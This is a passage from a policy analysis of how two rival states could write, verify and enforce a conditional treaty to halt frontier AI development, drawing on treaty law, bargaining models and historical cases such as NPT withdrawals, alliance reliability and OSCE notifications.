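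A and B have only months, so they should set up the organisation when they sign and have it publish a first set of conditions before any trigger occurs, while neither state is trying to escape a halt. They also need a default that neither can exploit for long. If the conditions remain unmet after six months, the halt could automatically continue for another three and then expire, unless four of the panel's five members vote to end it sooner. This would limit A's loss to nine months and assure B that A could not end the halt simply by waiting for the first deadline.

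### Where the four-month notice comes from

Finke would also let a state leave early if extraordinary events justified it, with four months' notice. That figure comes from a scenario in which State C, outside the agreement, obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. Construction takes about four months at the fastest pace so far, so a member that gave notice on the day it began could start a larger training run on the day C's site opened, with its existing lead intact. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined.

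The reasoning holds as long as C has to build something. Suppose instead that C is two years behind A, steals a copy of A's automated researchers and already has enough chips to run them at ten times today's pace. If A is in a halt and gives its four months' notice at once, C makes forty months of progress before A may restart. C passes A in the third month and is sixteen months ahead when the notice expires, so four months is far too long a notice period in this case.

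Four months' notice is too short for B, which needs protection from A, because A's companies will see a takeoff coming before anyone else does. Suppose the trigger is AI leading half of the research at any developer, and the share is rising by five percentage points a month, as Anthropic's did in 2026. If A gives notice when the share reaches 30%, its promise expires on the day the share reaches 50%, and A leaves lawfully just before it would have had to stop. If twelve months' notice were required, A would have to give it before AI led any of the research.

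A faster takeoff makes both problems worse, and no single notice period can solve them. A and B could deal with C separately, through an escalator clause that lets them match what C has done. They could then choose the notice period with each other in mind. This is compatible with Finke's position, since Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

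### What the law allows

Leaving out a withdrawal clause makes exit harder. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the parties consent, if they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that tries to leave without following these rules remains a party, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*, and may be in breach if it stops complying.

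A might still invoke Article 62 of the convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, lists its five requirements. The change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty. It must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations.

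The International Court of Justice applied these requirements strictly in its 1997 ruling on Hungary's attempt to abandon a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited political change, falling profits and new environmental knowledge. The court held that the new knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already had articles that let the two countries adapt to it. Kulaga quotes a lawyer who compares the doctrine to "a car that has never left the garage".

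A conditional commitment makes the argument even harder, because the treaty names the takeoff as its trigger, and State A could hardly claim in court that nobody had foreseen it. The drafters could rule out similar claims by listing other developments they expect, such as a breakthrough by State C.

Governments don't always accept such a narrow reading. In March 2019 Britain's attorney general told Parliament that a sovereign state could withdraw from a treaty that was no longer compatible with its fundamental interests. Kulaga finds signs of similar thinking in Russia and Denmark. If that view spread, A could present almost any large advantage as a fundamental interest.

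A withdrawal clause can also let A use an excuse that Article 62 rules out. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in the European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, lets a state leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must explain the events, but they need not be unforeseen, and the other members have no vote. If A and B copied that wording, A could name the takeoff as the extraordinary event.

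### How two states left

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its notice after talks with the United States, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice. It argued that the days it had served in 1993 still counted, so only one remained (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

North Korea also declared that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, PBS (2003) reported. Even on the stricter view that a new three-month notice period had begun, it ended on 10 April. By then, China and Russia had blocked an American-led effort to agree on a Security Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute. Japan said the treaty still applied to North Korea because the North had not followed the withdrawal procedure, VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported.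 North Korea has since tested six nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 its UN envoy was still denying that the treaty bound it, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

The first notice period did some good because it gave diplomats a deadline for persuading North Korea to stay. The second shows a drafting gap, which A and B can easily close by requiring that if a state cancels its notice, any later notice must run for the full period.

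The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was orderly by comparison. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the two sides had meant it to last indefinitely. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. AP's *Bush notifies Russia he is scuttling 1972 arms control treaty* explained that the United States could not carry out the missile tests it wanted until the notice expired. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began two days after that.

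Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. Russia could stay calm because its missiles could penetrate any defence the United States was likely to build. B would have no such reassurance if A left just before a takeoff, since an orderly exit would give B some warning but no way to keep up.

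### Whether to allow an exit at all

Supporters of exit rights argue that states sign more readily if they know they can leave. Evidence from environmental treaties suggests that states also care about how suddenly others can leave. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed 619 treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were more than ten times as high if the notice period was longer than a year than if it was exactly a year. But only about 2% of the treaties had such long periods, and in the previous decade the effect was reversed. The result is too fragile to prove that long notice attracts members, but it gives A and B little reason to fear that a year's notice would deter states from signing.

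In the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility that a state will leave also makes close cooperation less worthwhile from the start. If B could study A's data centres for a year and then withdraw, A would have good reason to show B's inspectors less.

The more serious objection is that a lawful exit removes much of the shame of leaving. In Finke's scenario, states stay in the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. If A breaks its promise, B can ask allies and chip suppliers to treat A as a cheat. But if A gives proper notice, it has kept its word, even though B ends up equally far behind.

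Scher and colleagues try to make leaving unattractive. A departing state would give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The other members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. But a state that leaves to use its chips is the least likely to hand them over. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, though both countries would have to trust the switches before installing them.

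The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a simpler rule that A and B could adapt. If a state is fighting a war when its twelve months' notice of withdrawal runs out, it stays in the treaty until the war ends. A and B could likewise allow withdrawal with twelve months' notice but pause the notice period during a halt, so that neither could leave to escape a halt that had already begun. If A gave notice in January and the panel declared the trigger in October, A would have to complete the halt, with inspectors in place throughout, and then serve the remaining three months' notice. A could accept this more easily because the halt cannot last longer than nine months.

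## Checking that each side would still want to comply

Even if the treaty gives a state no lawful way out of a halt, the state can still break its promise. The two states may have signed years before the halt is triggered, when neither knew which of them would be ahead. Once it is triggered, one of them leads and must give up a growing advantage to comply.

### Why a bargain both sides want can fail

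War destroys lives and wealth, so two hostile governments should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes don't. One government may hide or exaggerate its strength, so that the other misjudges what it would accept. Even governments that understand each other perfectly can face the commitment problem, because nobody can force either of them to keep its word.

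Fearon illustrates this problem with Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and its leaders might have liked to promise not to use their new strength against Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break that promise, so there was little point in making it. A declining state in Germany's position may go to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack.

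Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargains fail when a single shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing something valuable, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. If B fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. But if A's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%, A could then expect 64% from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves B at most 36%. B does better to fight at once, even though a lasting even split would give each side 50%. If A's chance were going to rise only to 70%, B could get up to 44% by waiting, and peace would be possible.

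The speed of A's rise matters as well as its size. If the rise took decades, A could compensate B by letting it have more than its share in the meantime. An AI takeoff would leave little time for that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

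A halt deals with the cause directly, since neither side's AI gets more capable while both comply. B then has to worry only about how far A could get before B noticed and responded. But Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that data centres keep growing during a pause, so a state that starts cheating later has more chips and advances faster. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but less than six months if it starts two years in. The halt sketched for A and B lasts nine months at most, so they would lose less than a third of the 12-month margin.

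### Patience helps enforcement but delays agreement

Rivals that expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to keep their word, because cheating now would lose them cooperation later. This reason disappears if the first betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a duel. Neither can count on punishing a betrayal, however often they expect to meet, because the victim would be dead. B would be in a similar position if one secret training run could put A permanently beyond B's power to punish.

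Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. Two states first hold out for the version of the deal that each prefers, then decide from day to day whether to keep it. If a state can survive being cheated, the deal is more likely to hold when leaders care about the future and detect cheating quickly. The formula multiplies the leaders' discount rate (how quickly future benefits lose value for them) by the time it takes to detect a breach, so if A's leaders become twice as impatient, B can compensate by detecting cheating in half the time.

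The same patience makes it harder to reach a deal in the first place, because the benefits of better terms last for years. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, they take a year on average to agree in the model's slowest outcome. If they discount it by 5%, they take two years.

A and B can reduce this problem by negotiating over less. A six-month halt gives them less to hold out for than permanent limits would, and the model predicts quicker agreement when the benefits last for a shorter time. It also predicts that states will not bargain seriously if they expect no deal to be enforceable, though they may sign something vague for political reasons. The political scientist Tingley finds that patience can even make war more likely when bargaining strength is about to shift, because the side about to weaken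 has more reason to fight if it expects a long future.

### The compliance calculation

Suppose each state has an even chance of leading when the trigger comes. If the states race, the leader gains 10 (in arbitrary units) and the other loses 10. Both also face a 5% risk of a disaster worth −100, which lowers each state's expected payoff by 5, to 5 for the leader and −15 for the other. Before anyone knows who will lead, racing is therefore worth −5 on average to each state. A pause gives each state 0, so both sign.

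When the trigger comes, suppose A leads. Racing is now worth 5 to A, while the pause is still worth 0. If A trains in secret and B fails to catch it in time, A gets 5. If B does catch it in time, the project stops and A gets only a penalty of 2. Writing *c* for the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

5 × (1 − *c*) − 2 × *c* = 5 − 7*c*

to A. This is below 0 only if *c* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. In general, the chance of being caught must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

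The result depends heavily on how dangerous the leader thinks its own project is.

| Leader's estimate of the risk of disaster | Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 83% |
| 2% | 8 | 80% |
| 5% | 5 | 71% |
| 8% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% or more | None | No inspection needed to deter it |

B has to catch a breach by A early enough to respond, which is harder than catching it eventually. In the earlier verification example, A needed three weeks of secret work to get beyond the reach of B's response, and B needed eleven days to confirm a breach and respond, so B had ten days to notice it. To have a 71% chance of noticing within ten days, B's inspectors would need about a 12% chance each day. If a faster takeoff cut A's three weeks to two, B would have only three days, and its inspectors would need about a 34% chance each day to have the same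 overall chance.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important assumption is that B can stop A after catching it. If A carried on openly and accepted the penalty, it would still gain 3 overall, and no number of inspectors would deter it. The penalty alone would then have to exceed 5 to deter A.

Gan's fuller model has a much lower detection threshold, about 32%. In its main example, a state gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from successful cheating and 1 from an open race. A state caught cheating ends up in the race, so it risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and the threshold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. Both states want to avoid an open race because each expects an equal share of control afterwards, so either can deter the other by threatening to restart. In the calculation for A and B, A is the leader and prefers a race to a pause, so a threat by B to restart would not deter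 it.

The follower may also be tempted to cheat, which the calculation for A and B ignores. In Gan's main example, a pause remains workable for almost 19 months if both states expect equal control after a race. If the leader expects 60% of the control, the pause remains workable for less than three months, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to break out.

A pause also has drawbacks for those who comply. Companies lose income, patients wait longer for new treatments, and inspectors learn some of A's secrets. If these drawbacks lower A's payoff from complying by just 1, the required chance of being caught rises from 71% to about 86%. Finally, interests differ within each state. A president facing an election may value a quick victory more than the country does, and a company may cheat without telling its government.

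All the values are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence. The calculation helps compare remedies, because each has to lower the gain from cheating, raise the penalty, or make B more likely to catch A in time.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

People agree on rules more easily when they don't know whom the rules will hurt, as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued about constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A and B will both be uncertain enough to sign if each puts its own chance of leading below 75%. If a state's chance of leading is *q*, racing is worth 5*q* − 15(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 15, to it, which is below 0 when *q* is less than 75%.

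A is already seven months ahead, so it may put its chance of leading at 90%. Racing would then be worth 3 to A, so A would sign only if B offered it something worth more. If B agreed with A's estimate, racing would be worth −13 to B, so B could make a generous offer and still do better than by racing. Overconfidence is a harder problem. If each state thinks it has an 80% chance of leading, each expects to gain 1 from racing and both refuse to sign, although they cannot both be right.

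This is a good reason to sign early, while the trailing state could still plausibly take the lead. Both states may accept inspectors, deposits and penalties while each thinks it might need them against the other. But signing early doesn't reduce the later temptation to cheat, since whichever state leads still gains 5 by doing so.

### Public pledges and costs paid in advance

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a promise that an actor cannot break, or cannot break without significant loss, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. If a state loses nothing by making a statement, the statement reveals little, because a state that intended to cheat would say the same thing.

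The simplest way to discourage a leader from breaking a promise is to make it in public, so that voters and other governments can punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether this could help the United States convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may be unable to if the country that broke it has become dominant.

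Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties, both greatest in a fast takeoff. First, a loss that seems large today may seem trivial to a state that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue more bluntly in *The Manhattan Trap* that no realistic commitment between states can change their preferences when they believe their survival is at stake.

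Public pledges may still help in less extreme cases, where rivals doubt that AI can deliver lasting dominance, that the United States will achieve it first, or that it would want to use such power against them. Patell and Guest think modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack. A's pledge would also strengthen officials inside A who wanted to comply, but B would be unwise to rely on it.

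A could instead spend heavily before the trigger, for example on the joint inspection system. If the spending is only meant to show that A is serious, it is weak evidence, because a state that planned to cheat might spend the same amount for a chance at a much larger gain. The spending also doesn't affect A's later decision, since A still gains 5 by cheating even if it has already spent 3. Spending in advance therefore helps only if it makes cheating harder. For example, A could move its chips into a few sites that inspectors can watch, and demolish or convert the buildings where it might have hidden a project.

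### Deposits and shared gains

A deposit raises the penalty without requiring B to seize anything in a crisis. If A stood to lose a deposit worth 10 as well as the penalty of 2, the chance of being caught needed to deter A would fall from 71% to about 29%. B should not hold the deposit, because it would then have a reason to make false accusations. The panel could hold the deposit in a neutral country and release it to B only after confirming a breach.

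When Iran and the United States settled the dispute over the American hostages in Tehran in 1981, they put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account at a third country's bank to pay American claims that a tribunal upheld. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. From late 1992 Iran let the balance stay below that minimum, so the money already in the account was better security than the promise to add more.

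A fast takeoff would make a cash deposit a weaker deterrent. If the leader's prize rose from 10 to 100, the required chance of being caught would go back up to about 89%, even with the deposit. Computing power would hold its value better, since chips become more useful as AI improves. Each state could keep some of its chips in a neutral country and lose them after a confirmed breach. But the host might be tempted to seize the chips, and a state that expected to win outright with its remaining chips might accept the loss.

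Sharing the gains from a pause would make compliance more attractive. In the calculation, the two states are 10 better off in total if they pause than if they race, so they have a gain to divide. If B gave A, the leader, anything worth between 5 and 15 for staying halted, both would do better than in a race. B could deliver this in weekly instalments, each after a clean inspection, so that A always had something to lose. It is less clear what B could offer that would still matter to A in a takeoff. Access to markets and minerals might be enough for a government that expected a modest advantage from winning, but not for one that expected lasting dominance.

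The leader could also share the benefits of its AI with the other side. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. If the winner of the race had to hand over enough to cut its prize from 10 to 4, racing would be worth −1 to the leader, so it would no longer be tempted to race. But a promise to share after winning has the same commitment problem, because a dominant A could keep everything. A would have to start sharing the benefits before it became dominant.

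The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind MIRI's draft agreement, suggests giving members supervised access to each other's computing clusters for socially useful work. States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips and be barred from selling AI services to members. These incentives could attract countries that want the ordinary benefits of AI. The team accepts that a state may still "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. Other states with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

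### Short steps and the power to stop each other

States that distrust each other often proceed in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. A and B could renew the halt every week instead of committing to six months. At ten times today's pace, though, a week of secret work would give A what now takes ten weeks, so the steps would have to be very short to protect B. Each renewal would also reopen the negotiations and give A a lawful chance to leave when its advantage was growing fastest. Small steps suit the period before the trigger better, when the states could open one data centre at a time to inspectors.

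A short halt protects the leader, A, even if the follower, B, cheats. In Gan's analysis, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so it could cheat undetected throughout a nine-month halt and still be behind. This reassures A more than B, and it depends on B having fewer chips. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that could enforce agreed limits, suggests testing any agreement by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. Inspections alone may look weak by this test, because a state that keeps working data centres can defect suddenly.

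Giving each side a way to stop the other does well on this test. If B could remotely shut down A's listed data centres, A could not accept the penalty and carry on. B could act within hours, without having to restart its own dangerous research. This would be the best remedy in a fast takeoff, but it is one of the least developed and would not work on hidden chips. B might also use it during an unrelated dispute, when A's hospitals and banks depended on the same data centres.

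A and B could reduce that risk by requiring the panel's approval for each shutdown and exempting a small number of sites that serve hospitals and other essential users. They could also start with a simpler design, in which the chips stop working unless both states send a fresh authorisation every few days. Either state could then shut down the other's computing by not sending one. A technical fault could also cause a shutdown, so each site would need a short grace period, which the drafters would have to count as part of the response time.

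*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that AI agents might also serve as commitment devices because they can carry out actions under complex conditions. But two governments that feared losing control of AI would be reluctant to let an AI system decide when to enforce the halt.

### Whether a shared fear of disaster is enough

Many supporters of a pause reject the assumption that the leading state wants to win the race. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and loss of control are also greatest in that case. If governments understood this, they would prefer to cooperate.

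Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this reply holds. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing brings a 15% risk of losing control of a superintelligence. The key variable is how bad each state thinks that outcome would be, compared with the value of winning safely. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Their equations then give three results:

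- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, but races if it expects the other to race.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, A and B mainly need to reassure each other, so inspections could be enough without heavy penalties. When the states are unequal, a cautious leader can also pause while the follower races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. That evidence shows rising concern, but a government may worry about AI in general and still believe its own project is safe.

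The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts the risk of disaster at 3% and B puts it at 20%. B would not race even if it led, but A would gain 7 by cheating, so the chance of catching A would have to exceed 78% to deter it. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences to future work. A's estimate might be low because its officials would hear mostly from the companies that built the systems and wanted to continue. A might also think that a careful secret project would be safer than an open race, particularly if B had stopped.

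Beliefs can change during the halt too. If safety research goes well, A might lower its estimate from 10% to 4%. Cheating that was worth nothing when the halt began would then be worth 6, and the chance of being caught needed to deter it would rise to 75%. A government could also exaggerate its fear during negotiations to seem trustworthy.

Very strong fear of a race causes a different problem, because it can make the threat to restart hard to believe. In one version of Gan's model, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay halted than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly. When Gan lowers the risk to 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the states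 gain so little from pausing that the agreement is workable for only a few days at the assumed cost of monitoring.

A and B should therefore punish cheating with lost deposits, lost chip supplies and shutdowns, which a frightened government could still be willing to impose. They should also design their inspections for a leader who is not very afraid. If A puts the risk at 2%, inspectors need a better than 80% chance of catching A in time if it cheats. If A is more frightened than that, the only waste is the money spent on some extra inspectors.

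## How often states keep conditional promises

The calculation for A and B used invented numbers, but governments have made conditional promises to each other for centuries. The most studied is the military alliance, in which a state typically promises to fight if someone attacks its partner. Like a promised halt, an alliance can be easy to sign but very damaging to honour.

### Counting kept promises

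Early studies found that allies joined their partners' wars only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many of those allies had never promised to join, because some treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region and many do not require anyone to fight. When they took the exact terms into account, they found that states kept their promises 74.5% of the time.

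Their sample ran from 1816 to 1945. Storm (2023) explains the method in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Researchers take a list of wars, look up the alliances of each state involved, and check whether events met the treaty's conditions, in which case the promise applied. An ally kept its promise if it fought on its partner's side or stayed neutral, whichever it had agreed to do. It broke the promise if it stayed out after agreeing to help, or if it fought against its partner.

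The exact terms of a promise can decide whether a conflict counts as a test of it. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, both Pakistan and the United States belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. But the United States had limited its promise under that treaty to communist aggression, so the promise did not apply. A separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence, and Storm counts the war as a test of that agreement.

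In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same approach but extended the period to 2003. They found that states kept only 50% of their alliance promises. For defence pacts alone, the share was 41%, and it fell steeply after the Second World War. Storm's figures imply that allies kept about 36 of 59 defence promises before 1945 (61%) and 6 of 43 from 1945 onwards (14%).

The newest estimate is higher. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that wars activated over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but trace the drop in that group to a few closely related cases. A war that activates several alliances can count several times, so a few conflicts can lower the average considerably.

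The estimates also depend on what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as taking part in a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. By that standard, the United States kept none of its alliance promises between 1945 and 2003. Storm examined the American cases and found only five real tests. Two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend.

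Another of the five was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan. The United States sent warships, escorted supply convoys and provided missiles, and China did not invade. The case counts as a broken promise because American forces stayed out of the fighting. The wording of the treaty makes that classification doubtful, since most American defence treaties of the period require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

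Researchers can also count a promise as kept when it did little for the state it was meant to help. Britain and France kept their promise to Poland by the usual definition, because they declared war on Germany two days after it invaded in 1939. But they did little to help Poland, which fell within about five weeks. If A stopped its large training runs but left its automated researchers working, its promise might likewise be counted as kept while B fell further behind. A and B therefore need to define compliance by what has to stop and by when.

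### Why the doubtful promises get tested

These percentages cover only promises that were tested, and an attacker has some choice over which ones to test. A government planning a war will usually avoid a victim whose allies seem certain to fight. The most reliable alliances may therefore never appear in the data, because they prevented the war that would have tested them.

Suppose states have made 80 firm defence promises, which allies would keep 95% of the time, and 20 doubtful ones, which they would keep 30% of the time. If attackers test 5% of the firm promises and half of the doubtful ones, they will test four firm promises and ten doubtful ones. Allies will keep about seven of these fourteen, so a researcher will report a rate of about 50%, although the rate would have been 82% if every promise had been tested.

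Selection could have a large effect in practice. Storm calculates that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active from 1945 to 2003. NATO's members have invoked their promise of mutual defence once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the studies leave that case out because the attacker was not a state. However, we cannot infer from selection how reliable the untested alliances are, since some may have gone untested simply because nobody wanted to attack their members.

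Selection would work differently for an AI pause. No attacker chooses when a takeoff happens, and a firm promise by A would not prevent one, so even a reliable promise would be tested. This is a reason not to apply the most pessimistic alliance figures directly to A, although the test would come just when A had the most to gain from breaking its promise.

Governments also choose which promises to make. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with many treaties because those treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. A good record of compliance with such treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would keep more demanding promises.

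Nieman and Gibler (2023) report in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* that a state's reliability as an ally depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, not on its domestic institutions. Many researchers had expected democracies to be more reliable. If Nieman and Gibler are right, B should pay less attention to A's political system than to whether A could break the promise and get away with it.

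### Ukraine's question in February 2022

The Vienna Document is a set of military transparency rules for the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Members must give notice of any military activity involving at least 9,000 troops. A member worried about unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call a consultation and then a meeting of all members, who can make recommendations. The commitments are political, so no court can enforce them.

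On Friday, 11 February 2022, Ukraine demanded that Russia explain its troop movements by Sunday, according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). Russia replied but provided none of the details Ukraine wanted. It said the request was an attempt to distract attention from Ukraine's own military activities, Embassy Life reported. Russia then refused to attend the OSCE meetings, saying it was doing nothing it had to report, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*.

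Forty-four states attended the consultation without Russia. At the full meeting on 18 February, Ukraine estimated that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were near its border and in occupied Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records Ukraine's complaint that Russia would probably ignore any recommendations. Russia invaded six days later.

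The number of troops was at least fourteen times the threshold, but the threshold applies to each exercise under a single command, so a state can try to stay below it by describing one large operation as several small ones. When Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia asked Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia that month, Belarus also insisted that the exercise was too small to require notice. It cooperated more than Russia had, answering the request, attending the meetings and inviting Lithuanian and Latvian observers, but it gave no troop numbers. According to the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Lithuania replied that a Belarusian general had said in January that almost all of Belarus's armed forces would take part.

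Lithuania also objected that voluntary gestures could not replace the agreed measures. B should expect A to offer similar gestures, such as a guided tour of one data centre instead of the computing records.

The procedure ran smoothly, and Ukraine got from its first question to the final meeting in a week. Russia's silence was informative, because a government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it. But the agreement set no consequence for silence. Russia had given similar answers in 2014 and 2021, as Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* recounts, so it knew it would suffer little for evading the questions, while an honest answer would have exposed its plan to invade.

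The panel proposed for A and B would count a refused test as a positive result, so a refusal would start the halt instead of only prompting another meeting. That would be a real improvement on the Vienna Document, but it still would not force A to obey the halt.

### The launch notices that continued

The United States and Russia have a much better record of giving notice of missile launches. In 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles from a submarine, and the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat (Maloney 2024, *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*). Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, launch area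 and expected impact area.

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its foreign ministry said it would keep sending the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement, and in October it said it was still doing so. Russia also warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The Kremlin said that it had given about thirty minutes' notice and that the 1988 agreement did not apply, because the Oreshnik has a shorter range than the missiles the agreement covers.

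New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 launch-notification agreement has no end date. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues conclude in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (May 2026) that both countries are still complying with it. Because the notices are confidential, they infer this mainly from the absence of accusations by either country that the other has stopped. This evidence is indirect, but an unannounced launch would be hard to hide from early-warning satellites, and the other government would have a motive to publicise it.

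A more ambitious version of the same idea failed. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock, but it never opened. The governments disagreed about funding, taxes and legal liability as well as missile defence. A and B could lose years in the same way over the inspectors they need to have in place before a trigger, so they have good reason to settle funding, taxes and liability early.

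The United States and Russia were less reliable under the Hague Code of Conduct, a broader 2002 agreement that also requires launch notices. The United States delayed its notices while it waited for the arrangements with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not complying. The United States began sending them in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Sending a notice was about as easy under this code as under the 1988 agreement, so the difference in compliance probably had more to do with whether the other side reciprocated.

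India and Pakistan have had an agreement to notify each other of missile launches since 2005, and Alberque and colleagues found that each complains that the other has failed to report launches it should have. The agreement also leaves out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident two days later. An AI agreement could have a similar gap if it listed the kinds of system that states must report but left out a dangerous one.

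### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

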